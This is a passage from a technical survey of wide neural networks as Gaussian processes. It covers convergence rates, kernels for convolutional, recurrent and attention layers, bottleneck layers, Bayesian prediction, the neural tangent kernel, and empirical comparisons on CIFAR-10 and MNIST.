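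Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026), in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, need only a finite third moment of the weights. They replace the weights with Gaussian weights of the same mean and variance, one layer at a time, and add up the errors. Because the mean and variance match, the first two orders of a Taylor expansion agree and only third-order terms remain. A direct estimate of these terms for layer l is of order N_{l+1}³/√N_l, which vanishes in the sequential limit but diverges if the layers are equally wide. However, the layers above already have Gaussian weights at that step, and averaging over those weights removes the factor N_{l+1}³. The resulting rate for one input is 1/√N in total variation and in the 1-Wasserstein distance. It assumes Gaussian biases, Gaussian input weights and a bounded φ with three bounded derivatives, which includes tanh but not ReLU. In the 2-Wasserstein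 distance their theorems give only N^(−1/8) for deep networks.

### How the bounds depend on depth

In Basteri and Trevisan's bound, each layer multiplies the error from the layers before it by σ_w times the largest slope of φ. For ReLU with σ_w² = 2 this factor is √2, so 20 layers multiply an early error by about 1,000. The true error grows far more slowly, since each additional layer in the ReLU example adds only about 5/N to the variance of the kernel.

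Because Celli's constants are explicit, depth and width can grow together in her bounds. For general weights and nonlinearities, her bound tends to zero if L stays below (½ log₂ N)^(1/3) by a fixed margin. This is a severe restriction, since even L = 3 requires a width above 2⁵⁴. For Gaussian weights and ReLU or linear units at the variance that keeps the signal size constant, she obtains the rate √(L/N). Depth can then grow almost as fast as width, which fits the role of L/N in the exact output distribution. With a bounded φ and a bias variance more than about 1.9 times the weight variance, the early layers' contributions shrink geometrically and the bound doesn't grow with depth.

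### Whole functions

Convergence at every finite list of inputs does not settle some questions about the random function, such as the distribution of its maximum over a region. For example, the outputs of networks of step units converge at every finite list of inputs, even though these networks have jumps and their limit does not. Matthews and colleagues exclude such questions by considering only countably many inputs. Hanin's theorem covers them because it gives convergence as a random continuous function on any closed and bounded region, but it gives no rate.

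Cammarota, Marinucci and colleagues (2023), in *A Quantitative Functional Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and inputs on a sphere, using a distance weaker than the 2-Wasserstein distance. Their rate depends on the smoothness of φ. It is 1/√N for the error function and polynomials, but only (log N)^(−3/4) for ReLU. Favaro and colleagues improved the ReLU rate in this weaker distance to 1/√N, at any depth. In the 2-Wasserstein distance between whole functions they obtain N^(−1/8), so halving the bound takes 256 times the width. For smooth φ, the same rate also holds for the largest gap between the two functions and between their derivatives.

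Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, obtain a rate of 1/√N for the largest gap on any closed and bounded region. They start from Basteri and Trevisan's bound on a grid of inputs, measure the error per input so that the bound does not grow with the number of grid points, and refine the grid until it fills the region. This works for one hidden layer and polynomial φ, because the random functions are then polynomials of bounded degree, which are determined by their values on a fine enough grid.

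The table collects the main rates for fully connected networks. The depth is arbitrary except in the last row.

| Setting | Distance | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian weights, one input | Total variation, 1-Wasserstein | 1/N | Favaro and colleagues |
| Gaussian weights, several inputs, invertible K | p-Wasserstein | 1/N | Trevisan |
| Gaussian weights, several inputs, any K | 2-Wasserstein | 1/√N | Basteri and Trevisan |
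| General weights, several inputs, invertible K | Convex | 1/√N | Celli |
| General weights, several inputs, any K | 1-Wasserstein | almost N^(−1/6ᴸ) | Balasubramanian and Ross |
| Gaussian weights, whole function, smooth φ | 2-Wasserstein, largest gap | N^(−1/8) | Favaro and colleagues |
| Gaussian weights, whole function, polynomial φ, one hidden layer | 2-Wasserstein, largest gap | 1/√N | Wiederhold and colleagues |

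### Constants and the number of inputs

An engineer can't tell from any of these rates whether 500 units are enough for a particular network. Most of the theorems prove that a constant exists without computing it. Celli's constants are explicit, but for one input and one hidden layer, the purely numerical factors in her bound multiply to more than 10²³. The bound covers the Kolmogorov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions, which never exceeds 1. It is therefore informative only at widths above 10⁴⁶, unless the one factor that depends on the input and the variances is tiny. The expansion for one hidden ReLU layer gave a total variation distance of about 0.9/N. For a deeper network, simulations like those of Matthews and colleagues are a better guide than any of the general bounds.

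The constants also grow with the number of inputs P. In Favaro and colleagues' bound for several inputs, the constant is at most of order P^(65/24), or about 260,000 for 100 inputs. They regard the exponent as an artefact of the proof. Wiederhold and colleagues show that for polynomial φ the 2-Wasserstein bound scales only as √(P/N). This scaling is unproved for most other nonlinearities, because the bound involves the smallest positive eigenvalue of K, which can shrink as inputs are added.

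Some dependence on P is unavoidable. In a linear network with one hidden layer of N units and at least P input coordinates, the outputs are exactly √q times a draw from the Gaussian process, where q is random with mean 1 and variance 2/N. The average squared size of the outputs after removing their correlations, **f**ᵀK⁻¹**f**/P, has variance 2/P under the Gaussian process and about 2/P + 2/N in the network. The network's variance is therefore about twice as large when P = N and 11 times as large when P = 10N. As a result, the total variation distance tends to zero only if P/N does, even though each output on its own is within order 1/N of its limit.

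## Convolutional, recurrent and attention layers

The kernel recursion and most of the convergence theorems apply to fully connected networks, in which each weight acts only once on each input. Convolutional, recurrent and attention layers use the same weights at many places in an image or a text. Gaussian readout weights can still be integrated out, because that step only requires the features to be held fixed. Whether the network approaches a Gaussian process then depends on whether its empirical kernel converges to a fixed matrix as the layers widen. This happens in convolutional and recurrent networks, but not in a standard attention layer with a fixed number of heads.

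### Convolutions

A convolutional layer slides a small filter over an image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The layer has N channels, and N plays the role of the width. Channel i has the pre-activation

h_{i,a}(x) = b_i + Σ_j Σ_β W_{ij,β} φ(h_{j,a+β}(x))

at position a, where the h on the right belong to the layer below, j runs over its channels and β over the F positions that the filter covers. The weights have variance σ_w²/(FN). For fixed activations below, the channels are independent and Gaussian, just like the units of a fully connected layer. Their covariances are averages over the N channels below, so they converge as N grows. The limiting kernel has one entry for each pair of positions:

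Kˡ_ab(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/F) Σ_β E[φ(u_{a+β}) φ(u′_{b+β})],

where u and u′ are Gaussian with covariances given by Kˡ⁻¹. For ReLU, each expectation is the arc-cosine formula again. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, and Garriga-Alonso, Rasmussen and Aitchison (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Networks as shallow Gaussian Processes*, established this limit, the latter also for residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output.

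Suppose that the readout has a separate weight for every channel and every one of the S positions. The output kernel is then

(σ_w²/S) Σ_a E[φ(u_a) φ(u′_a)],

which compares position a in one image only with position a in the other. These matching entries depend only on matching entries in the layer below, all the way down to the input. Sharing the filter across positions changes only the entries with a ≠ b, and those never reach the output. A network with a different filter at every position therefore has exactly the same Gaussian process. Novak and colleagues conclude that translation equivariance, the property that shifting an image shifts its features, plays no role in the Bayesian predictions of the infinite-channel network.

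Networks with shared filters and networks with separate filters at each position differ at finite width. On a uniformly grey image, all positions of a channel have the same pre-activation if they share a filter (ignoring the edges). For one layer of N ReLU channels without biases, the relative variance of K̂(x, x) is then 5/N. With separate filters at S positions, it is 5/(NS), because every position contributes an independent term. With 100 channels and 32 × 32 positions, the relative standard deviation is 22 percent for shared filters and 0.7 percent for separate filters.

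With pooling, weight sharing affects the kernel in the limit. Global average pooling averages each channel over all positions before the readout, so the output kernel becomes (σ_w²/S²) Σ_a Σ_b E[φ(u_a) φ(u′_b)], which includes the pairs with a ≠ b. For example, suppose a layer of ReLU channels, with filters three pixels wide and no biases, receives two strips of ten pixels. Each strip is black except for one bright pixel, at position 2 in the first and position 7 in the second. Without pooling, the outputs for the two strips are uncorrelated, because no position responds to both. Pooling makes the outputs identical, whereas if each position had its own filter, their correlation after pooling would be only 0.58.

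Pooling also increases the computation needed for the kernel. For a pair of CIFAR-10 images, which have 1,024 pixels each, the recursion needs 1,024 numbers per layer without pooling and about a million with it. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues report that evaluating their kernel for a pair of images takes about as much computation as one forward pass through the network with a single filter per layer. Where the exact formula has too many terms, Novak and colleagues estimate the kernel by Monte Carlo with random finite networks.

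### Recurrent networks and Tensor Programs

A recurrent network reads a sequence x_1, x_2, … and updates a hidden state s_t = φ(h_t) with the same matrices at every step:

h_t = W s_{t−1} + U x_t + b.

Reusing W breaks the layer-by-layer argument, but the damage turns out to be harmless. Given an earlier state s and the product g = Ws, the product of W with a later state s̃ has the same distribution as

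c g + W̃(s̃ − c s), with c = s·s̃/|s|²,

where W̃ is a fresh, independent copy of W. The number c is a ratio of two averages over N units, so it settles on a constant. Each unit's new pre-activation is therefore a fixed multiple of its old Gaussian value plus independent Gaussian noise, which is again Gaussian.

Yang generalized this argument. His Tensor Programs describe a network as a sequence of steps that each multiply a vector by a random Gaussian matrix, add vectors, or apply a function to each coordinate. By his main theorem, the average over units of almost any function of the program's vectors converges to a Gaussian expectation. In the limit, the vectors Ws and W̃s̃ have covariance σ_w² E[s s̃] if W and W̃ are the same matrix and zero covariance if they are different. The empirical kernel is such an average over units, so it converges for every network that can be written as a Tensor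 Program.

Yang's theorem covers convolutions, pooling, skip connections and gated recurrent networks. Batch normalisation standardises each unit over a batch of inputs, so it is a nonlinearity that acts on several inputs at once. Layer normalisation standardises each input over the units of a layer, and the mean and variance over those units become constants as width goes to infinity. The theorem excludes programs that use both a matrix and its transpose, such as the autoencoder with tied weights, whose output was a multiple of its input.

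For the recurrent network, the kernel between step t of one sequence and step s of another is

K_ts(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_u² x_t·x′_s/d + σ_w² E[φ(h_{t−1}(x)) φ(h_{s−1}(x′))],

where σ_u²/d is the variance of the entries of U. If t = s, the recursion involves only equal steps. It is then the same as for a feedforward network that uses a new matrix at every step and receives x_t as extra input. With new matrices the last term would vanish for t ≠ s, so the reuse of W shows only when one compares outputs at different steps, much as weight sharing in a convolution shows only between different positions.

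Yang compared the theory with recurrent networks of 1,000 units that read "The brown fox jumps over the dog" and a longer version with "quick" and "lazy" added. Across 100 random networks, the entries of the empirical covariance typically differed from the limit by at most a tenth of their size. In 100,000 networks, the final outputs for the two sentences followed the predicted joint Gaussian. The output after "lazy" in one sentence was strongly correlated with the output after "dog" in the other, because the preceding words were so similar. Yang then varied the width N from 32 to 8,192 in four architectures, including a recurrent network and a transformer, and the kernel error fell like 1/√N. Agazzi and colleagues prove an error bound of this order for the entries of the empirical kernel, if the nonlinearities have bounded slopes.

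Reservoir computing trains only the readout and leaves the recurrent weights random. Yang notes that in the wide limit this is exactly Gaussian process regression. In *Discrete signaling mediates chaotic regularization in recurrent neural networks*, Bauer, Keup and colleagues (2026) use the kernel to study chaotic networks as models of the cortex. They compare networks whose units switch between −1 and 1 at random times with networks whose units vary continuously. The two can have the same mean activity and autocorrelation for any single stimulus, but the correlation between their responses to two different stimuli evolves differently. Since that correlation is the kernel, they make different predictions. Chaos makes the functions rough over small changes in the stimulus but leaves them smooth over larger ones.

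### Why attention scores stay random

Attention is the layer through which a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, moves information between the tokens of a text. Let x_i be the feature vector of token i, for i = 1, …, T. The layer multiplies it by three random matrices to obtain a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, each with N coordinates. The score of token j for token i is

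p_ij = q_i·k_j/√N.

The softmax function turns the scores of token i into positive weights that sum to 1, A_ij = exp(p_ij)/Σ_m exp(p_im), and the output is the weighted average y_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. A set of three such matrices is called a head, and most layers combine the outputs of several heads through another random matrix.

The sum q_i·k_j has N terms with mean zero, so its typical size grows like √N, and dividing by √N leaves a random number of order 1 at any width. Widening the layer adds terms to each score but no further scores. One head always has T² of them per text, and every coordinate of the output uses the same ones. Given the scores, the coordinates are Gaussian, and for a wide layer their covariance between token a of text x and token b of text x′ is

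K̂_ab(x, x′) = Σ_i Σ_j A_ai(x) A_bj(x′) K_ij(x, x′),

where K_ij is the covariance of the values. K_ij settles on a constant as N grows, but the weights A stay random, and so does K̂. The mixture of Gaussians therefore survives at infinite width.

A text of two tokens shows the size of the effect. Suppose their features are uncorrelated with mean square 1 and all weight variances are 1 before the division by N. The two scores of the first token are then independent standard Gaussians, and each coordinate of its output has variance A_11² + A_12², which lies between 1/2 and 1. The relative variance of this number is 0.040, the same as for K̂(x, x) in a layer of 125 ReLU units. The output is only mildly heavy-tailed, with an excess kurtosis of 0.12, and the squares of any two output coordinates have a correlation of 0.019. Widening the layer doesn't reduce any of these numbers.

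Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, prove the general statement by adding scores to Tensor Programs. In the limit, the scores are jointly Gaussian with

Cov(p_ij, p_i′j′) = σ_Q² σ_K² E[x_i x_i′] E[x_j x_j′],

where σ_Q² and σ_K² are the weight variances for queries and keys, and the expectations are over one coordinate of the features. Different heads have independent scores. The scores are also independent of the limiting values, which makes the output distribution easy to simulate: one draws the scores, applies the softmax and then draws a Gaussian. In Yang's theorem, an average over the N coordinates converges to a constant. Here it converges to a conditional expectation given the scores, which is a random number. If a tanh and a Gaussian readout follow the attention layer, the readout's empirical kernel is such an average, and it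 stays random too.

The proof first shows that the scores converge, then that the average over coordinates approaches its conditional expectation given the finite-width scores. Finally, it replaces those scores with their Gaussian limits. The proof requires that the query and key matrices appear nowhere else in the network. It also assumes bounded features, though Sakai and colleagues consider this condition inessential.

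Their simulations used four tokens with uncorrelated features. With two heads and widths of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024, they drew 50,000 samples of one output coordinate and compared the estimated density with the predicted one. Over ten repetitions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two densities fell steadily as width increased. At width 256, the prediction also matched the samples for both 1 and 256 heads. They also tested the arrangement common in practice, in which each head has 64 dimensions and the width is 64 times the number of heads. The theorem does not formally cover this case, but the densities still agreed closely at widths of 64, 256 and 1,024.

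These comparisons each concern a single coordinate, whose distribution can be close to Gaussian. They do not test the dependence between coordinates, which affects the layers above. The theorem also covers only one attention layer, and Sakai and colleagues describe extending it to several layers as challenging.

### Infinitely many heads

Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Infinite attention*, let the number of heads H go to infinity along with the width. Each head has its own scores, so the kernel of the combined output is an average over H independent random kernels, and the law of large numbers applies again. The output becomes a Gaussian process with kernel

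Σ_i Σ_j K_ij(x, x′) E[A_ai(x) A_bj(x′)].

For an attention layer of width 1,000, the histogram of the output departed clearly from a Gaussian with one head but not with 100 heads.

Sakai and colleagues object that transformers typically have between 1 and 128 heads, far fewer than their width. How much this matters depends on the case. In the two-token example, the relative variance of the kernel is 0.040/H. With GPT-3's 96 heads, it is about 0.0004, the same as for a fully connected layer of 12,000 ReLU units, about GPT-3's width of 12,288. With the original transformer's 8 heads, it is the same as for a layer of 1,000 units.

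The infinite-head kernel has another drawback, because the expectation of a product of softmax weights has no known closed form. Hron and colleagues replace the softmax with the identity, A = p, for which the expectation is just the score covariance. The kernel then simplifies to

K_ab(x, x′) Σ_i Σ_j K_ij(x, x′)²,

so for each pair of inputs the layer merely multiplies the incoming kernel by one number. To get more out of the layer, they add positional encodings, random vectors that are more similar for nearby positions, together with layer normalisation or a skip connection. Placed on top of eight convolutional layers, the best attention kernel classified 80.7 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 80.4 percent for the best earlier kernel, which used local pooling. On film reviews from IMDb, attention raised the accuracy from 85.8 to 86.1 percent. With less informative word vectors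 and a smaller training set, attention and convolution both reached about 81 percent, and a plain average of the word vectors reached 73. So attention clearly beat plain averaging when the word vectors were poor, but it did no better than convolution there, and its gain over local pooling on images was small.

### Dividing the scores by N

Yang divides q_i·k_j by N instead of √N. The score is then an average over coordinates and converges to a constant, so ordinary Tensor Programs suffice and a single head has a Gaussian limit. Because queries and keys come from independent matrices, this constant is zero. In the simulations of Sakai and colleagues, the scores already have a standard deviation of only about 1/16 at width 256. In the limit, every weight A_ij equals 1/T, so attention becomes global average pooling and every token gets the same output.

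Using the same matrix for queries and keys avoids this collapse. The score of token j for token i then tends to the kernel value between the two tokens (for unit weight variance), so similar tokens get more weight. But the weights are the same for every draw of the network, and Hron and colleagues prove that no choice of fixed weights reproduces the kernel of a convolution. Fixed weights enter the kernel as products A_ai A_bj, which form a matrix of rank one over the pairs (i, j). A convolution with F > 1 filter positions needs a matrix with 1/F at F matching pairs and zero elsewhere, which has rank F.

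If each attention head puts all its weight on one filter position, chosen at random but the same for all images, the average over heads is exactly the convolutional kernel. The 1/√N scaling is therefore more expressive in principle, but this doesn't show that ordinary random query and key matrices come close to such a distribution.

In 2026, Agazzi and colleagues obtained a convergence rate for single-head attention, but only under Yang's scaling, which divides the scores by N. The error is of order 1/√N, provided that the limiting pre-activations have an invertible covariance matrix. They need this extra condition because scores are random at finite width but constant in the limit, so a linear relation between vectors can hold in the limit and fail in the network. They point out that dividing by √N would require a central limit theorem for the scores with an explicit rate.

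### The cost of an infinite transformer

Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, keep the softmax and the infinitely many heads, and estimate the expectation by sampling scores. A pair of texts has 2T² scores, and factorising their covariance matrix directly would take of order T⁶ operations. But the covariance of two scores is a product of two token covariances, so one can instead factorise the 2T × 2T token covariance matrix as LLᵀ, fill a 2T × 2T matrix Z with independent standard Gaussians, and read the scores off the diagonal blocks of LZLᵀ. This takes of order T³ operations.

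With M samples and P training examples, one prediction takes of order PMT³ operations, and the sampling error is of order √(P/M). A forward pass through a finite transformer takes about NT² operations. For long texts, the infinite network takes more computation to evaluate because computing its kernel requires the covariance of every pair of tokens.

Davidovich and Ringel use the running time of the kernel predictor to limit what such networks can learn. In their definition, a network captures a task if, after training on small instances, it can handle instances of any larger size T with a number of further examples that grows only like log T. The kernel predictor would then solve the task in roughly T³ time, so an infinite transformer cannot capture a task that needs more. If finite transformers approach the kernel predictor at the rate Davidovich and Ringel assume, their limit is roughly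 T². In the experiments, transformers captured sorting and the copying of repeated patterns. They failed on parsing a context-free grammar, as the bound predicts, but also on shortest paths and minimum cuts, which the bound allows.

### A narrow layer between wide ones

A fixed number of attention heads keeps the kernel random, and so does a hidden layer of fixed width B between wide layers. Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle (2020) call such a layer a bottleneck in *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes*. Autoencoders often have one because they compress their input into a few numbers.

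The wide layers up to the bottleneck form a Gaussian process with B independent outputs, and the layers after the bottleneck form a second Gaussian process that takes those outputs as inputs. The whole network converges to a composition of the two, known as a deep Gaussian process. Convergence of the second part at any fixed list of inputs is not enough to prove this, because its inputs are random and change as the first part widens. Agrawal and colleagues therefore show that the second part converges uniformly enough over its inputs.

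For B ReLU units with σ_w² = 2 and no biases, the kernel of the bottleneck has a relative variance of 5/B, and the wide layers above leave its diagonal unchanged. The squares of two outputs at the same input then have correlation 5/(2B + 15), the same as in a network with one hidden layer of B units. With B = 10 this is 0.14, regardless of how wide the other layers are or how many follow the bottleneck. Labels for one output therefore still give information about another, unlike in an ordinary NNGP.

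Biases can remove the dependence between outputs. Each further wide layer changes the variance from K to σ_b² + (σ_w²/2)K. If σ_w² is below 2, the random part of the variance shrinks with every layer, and the outputs become independent at great depth. If σ_w² is above 2, the random part grows along with the rest, and the dependence remains. Agrawal and colleagues find a similar transition, determined by the weight variance.

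A bottleneck also changes the infinite-depth limit of a ReLU network, where the outputs at any two inputs of equal length would otherwise become identical. With σ_w² = 2 and no biases, infinitely many wide layers above the bottleneck still drive the correlation between the outputs to 1 for any fixed draw of the bottleneck. The outputs are then f(x) = √K̂(x, x) Z and f(x′) = √K̂(x′, x′) Z with the same Gaussian Z, but the factors multiplying Z are random and differ between inputs. If the bottleneck is the first hidden layer and has B units, and x and x′ are orthogonal and equally long, the squares of the two outputs have correlation 2B/(2B + 15). This is 0.57 for ten units and approaches 1 as B goes to infinity. In experiments on three datasets, Agrawal and colleagues found that narrowing one hidden layer of the infinite network could raise the likelihood of the data under the model.

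## Predicting with the Gaussian process, and comparison with trained networks

Once we have a kernel, we can predict from training data using only linear algebra, without training any weights. Whether the predictions match those of a trained finite network depends mostly on the architecture.

### Conditioning on the training data

As in the regression on fixed features, the P training labels are y_μ = f(x_μ) + ξ_μ with independent Gaussian noise of variance κ, but f is now a draw from the Gaussian process. We want to predict f(x) at a new input x. Let **k** be the vector of the P kernel values K(x, x_μ). The labels have covariance matrix K + κI, and their covariances with f(x) are the entries of **k**.

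Split f(x) into a weighted sum of the labels and a remainder,

f(x) = **c**ᵀ**y** + e,

and choose **c** so that e is uncorrelated with every label. The covariance of e with the labels is **k** − (K + κI)**c**, which vanishes for **c** = (K + κI)⁻¹**k**. Because all these variables are jointly Gaussian, e is then independent of the labels, and observing them does not change its distribution. Given the data, f(x) is therefore Gaussian with

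mean **k**ᵀ(K + κI)⁻¹**y** and variance K(x, x) − **k**ᵀ(K + κI)⁻¹**k**.

The mean is the ridge regression formula for a single finite network with K in place of K̂.

With one training point x₁, the matrix is a single number:

mean K(x, x₁) y₁/(K(x₁, x₁) + κ) and variance K(x, x) − K(x, x₁)²/(K(x₁, x₁) + κ).

For two orthogonal inputs, the ReLU kernel with three hidden layers from the earlier example has variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.605. If one input has the label y₁ = 1 and κ = 0.1, the prediction at the other input, x, has mean 0.55 and variance 0.667. With one hidden layer the covariance is only 0.318, so the label has less effect on the prediction, which has mean 0.29 and variance 0.908. If the label were 10 instead of 1, the means would be ten times as large, but the variances would stay the same because the variance formula does not contain **y**. The variance therefore reflects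 how far a new input is from the training inputs, as measured by the kernel, but not how surprising the labels are.

One can classify by regressing on class labels encoded as numbers. Lee and colleagues used one output per class, with target 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for the others, and predicted the class with the largest mean. The outputs are independent and share one kernel, so ten classes need only one matrix factorisation.

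That factorisation takes about P³/3 multiplications, and K has P² entries to store. For 50,000 training images, this is about 4 × 10¹³ multiplications and 20 gigabytes in double precision. Lee and colleagues took between 180 and 220 seconds to solve the equations for the full MNIST dataset of handwritten digits and 1,000 test images. Ten times as many training images would take 1,000 times as long. Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves use the Nyström approximation, which replaces K with a matrix of lower rank r built from r selected examples and reduces the time to order r²P.

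### The posterior of a finite network

The formulas condition the limiting process on the data. One could instead condition a finite network and then let it become wide. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that the two orders give the same result. The proof is short. If ℓ(**f**) is the likelihood of the labels, the posterior average of any quantity h(f) is

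E[h(f) ℓ(**f**)] / E[ℓ(**f**)],

where both averages are over the prior. If h and ℓ are bounded and continuous, convergence of the prior makes the numerator and the denominator converge, and so the ratio converges too. The likelihood must depend on the weights only through the outputs and must not change with width. Gaussian noise and softmax classification both qualify, but conditioning on exact labels does not. The theorem also covers limits that are not Gaussian.

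They checked this with rejection sampling, which draws a network from the prior and keeps it with a probability proportional to its likelihood. The kept networks are exact samples from the posterior. For networks with three hidden layers and the error function as the activation, they drew two million networks at each of the widths 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The posterior mean and covariance approached those of the Gaussian process as the width grew. Fewer than one network in 200 was kept even on a very small dataset, so this method can't be used to test the theorem on a dataset like CIFAR-10.

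### Why only the readout weights learn

By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of the hidden weights V is proportional to

p(V) N(**y**; 0, K̂ + κI),

where K̂ depends on V. In a very wide network nearly every V gives K̂ ≈ K, so the second factor is almost the same for all of them. The labels then give no reason to prefer some hidden weights over others, and the hidden weights keep their prior distribution. This requires P to stay fixed while N grows. Helias and colleagues put it in terms of representations: those inside the network do not depend on the training targets.

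Given the features, the readout weights do depend on the labels. Their posterior mean is

ŵ = (σ_w²/N) Φᵀ(K̂ + κI)⁻¹**y**,

so each weight shifts by an amount of order 1/N, while its prior standard deviation is of order 1/√N. Take the one-point example with a single hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units and σ_w² = 2. A typical weight shifts by about 0.0013 and has a prior standard deviation of 0.045, so the shift is about 3 percent of the random spread. But the shifts all line up with the features of x₁, and the 1,000 small contributions add up to 0.91, close to the label of 1.

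Hron and colleagues prove a related result for the weights. When each weight has unit prior variance and the network multiplies it by σ_w/√N, the posterior of any fixed finite group of weights, including readout weights, converges to its prior as N grows. Of the parameters, only the output bias has a different posterior in the limit. They warn that the result has limited relevance to finite networks. The example shows why, since the data change the sum over all readout weights, which no fixed finite group captures.

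### Gradient descent on the readout alone

So far the readout weights have learned by Bayes' rule. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, which introduced no Bayesian machinery into training at all, shows that ordinary gradient descent gives the same answer if it changes only the readout. Start from random weights, freeze the hidden layers and reduce the squared error in small steps. The network is linear in the weights that still move, and its outputs at the training inputs follow

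d**f**/dt = −ηK̂(**f** − **y**),

where η is the learning rate. If K̂ is invertible, the training error decays to zero. For a very wide network that starts with outputs f₀, the final output at x is

f₀(x) + **k**ᵀK⁻¹(**y** − **f**₀) = **k**ᵀK⁻¹**y** + [f₀(x) − **k**ᵀK⁻¹**f**₀].

The first term on the right is the posterior mean for κ = 0. The bracket is the remainder e for a random draw from the prior, so its variance equals the posterior variance. Training from each random start therefore produces an independent sample from the noise-free posterior. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* attributes this idea, called "sample-then-optimize", to earlier work on linear models by Matthews and others.

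Suppose a network with three hidden layers starts with f₀(x₁) = −0.5 and f₀(x) = 0.2, and the label at x₁ is 1. Training raises the output at x₁ by 1.5 and the output at x by 0.605 × 1.5, to 1.11. Over many random starts, the final output at x has mean 0.605 and variance 0.634, matching the exact posterior computed earlier. To sample the posterior with label noise, one can add Gaussian noise of variance κ to each label and penalise the distance of the readout weights from their starting values.

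### Training every layer

In practice people train all the layers. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that, in a suitable infinite-width limit, the outputs then follow the same equation with a different kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) Θ. Θ(x, x′) is the product of the derivatives of f(x) and f(x′) with respect to a parameter, summed over all weights and biases. The readout layer's terms sum to K, and the layers below add further terms. In this limit Θ is deterministic and stays constant during training.

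For ReLU networks with σ_w² = 2 and no biases, the recursion is

Θˡ(x, x′) = Kˡ(x, x′) + (1 − θ/π) Θˡ⁻¹(x, x′), starting from Θ⁰ = K⁰,

where θ is the angle between the inputs under Kˡ⁻¹. After three hidden layers, the two orthogonal inputs have Θ(x₁, x₁) = 4 and Θ(x, x₁) = 1.06. Raising the output at x₁ by 1 now raises the output at x by only 1.06/4 = 0.265, compared with 0.605 when only the readout learns. One reason is that the input weights account for a quarter of Θ(x₁, x₁) but contribute nothing to Θ(x, x₁), because the inputs are orthogonal.

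Over random initializations, the fully trained output at x has mean 0.265 and variance 0.750. The variance must exceed the posterior variance of 0.634, because the posterior coefficients leave the smallest remainder. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* points out that the distribution after full training is still Gaussian but is generally not the posterior of any probabilistic model. Networks whose NTK is a multiple of K, such as linear networks without biases, are an exception. In a test with 100 tanh networks of width 8,192 and 128 training examples, the mean and variance of the trained outputs followed the NTK formulas throughout training. The Gaussian process posterior was similar but visibly different.

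Training still changes the hidden activations by only a vanishing amount in this limit, so the NTK describes training in which the hidden layers learn almost no new features.

### The first comparisons, on fully connected networks

Lee and colleagues published the first large comparison for deep networks in 2018. They trained fully connected networks on squared error with Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. For each combination of dataset size, depth, width and nonlinearity, they tried about 250 random settings of the learning rate, weight variances and other options. For the Gaussian process, they tried 900 pairs of weight and bias variances at each depth. They chose the best settings for both on separate validation images. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

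| Training images | Process, ReLU | Network, ReLU | Process, tanh | Network, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.1 | 32.3 | 37.0 | 33.8 |
| 10,000 | 47.8 | 45.5 | 47.7 | 44.3 |
| 45,000 | 55.7 | 53.1 | 55.6 | 50.3 |

On MNIST with 50,000 training images, the Gaussian process scored 98.75 percent and the ReLU network 98.64. Chance could easily produce this difference of 11 images out of 10,000 test images, but the gaps on CIFAR-10 are too large to be due to chance. Wider networks also came closer to the process. Lee and colleagues remarked that networks are supposed to be powerful because they learn representations, but that they saw no clear advantage from this learning.

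They also tested the predicted variance. They sorted the test images by variance, put them in groups of 100, and compared each group's predicted squared error with its actual squared error. The two were strongly correlated. The variance depends on the kernel and not on the labels, so this correlation means the process tended to make larger errors on images that were far from the training set under the kernel.

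All of these accuracies are poor for CIFAR-10, because fully connected networks ignore which pixels are neighbours. The experiments show that the Gaussian process is as good as a trained network when the architecture is poorly suited to the task. Later work compared the two using architectures that suit the task well.

### Convolution, pooling and training tricks

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with their corresponding kernels on CIFAR-10. It used three architectures: fully connected networks with three layers of 2,048 units, and convolutional networks with eight layers of 512 channels, either with or without global average pooling before the readout. When the networks were trained with a small learning rate and no regularisation, the setup closest to the theory, the kernels beat the fully connected networks and the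 convolutional networks without pooling, but did worse than the convolutional networks with pooling.

Then they added common training tricks one at a time:

- Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points everywhere. It pulls the weights towards zero, whereas regularising the NTK in effect pulls them towards their starting values.
- A learning rate too large for the linear theory helped by 1 to 2 points in most cases, and by 5 points in one convolutional setting.
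- Weight decay together with early stopping added 10 to 15 points for convolutional networks without pooling, which then beat the kernels.
- Averaging the predictions of several trained networks closed most of the gap for fully connected networks. The posterior mean is already an average over all networks, so a single network has extra random error that the kernel does not have.

So the fully connected networks did worse than the kernels mainly because of random variation between networks, which doesn't explain why the pooled networks did better. Whitening the images, which removes correlations between pixels, brought the pooled kernel to within 1 or 2 points of the pooled networks.

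The study also found that the NNGP kernel was usually more accurate than the NTK on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST when the noise variance κ was tuned separately for each kernel, even though the NTK corresponds to training all layers and the NNGP kernel to training only the last. The NNGP kernel also needed about half the memory and computation. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues recommend trying it first on a new problem.

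Tuning κ matters because it acts much like stopping gradient descent early and protects against rounding errors. The eigenvalues of K fall off as a power law, so for a large enough dataset the smallest ones are below the computer's numerical precision. Pooled kernels failed beyond about 10,000 images in 32-bit arithmetic, and should fail in 64-bit arithmetic only at around 10 billion.

### Kernels on millions of images

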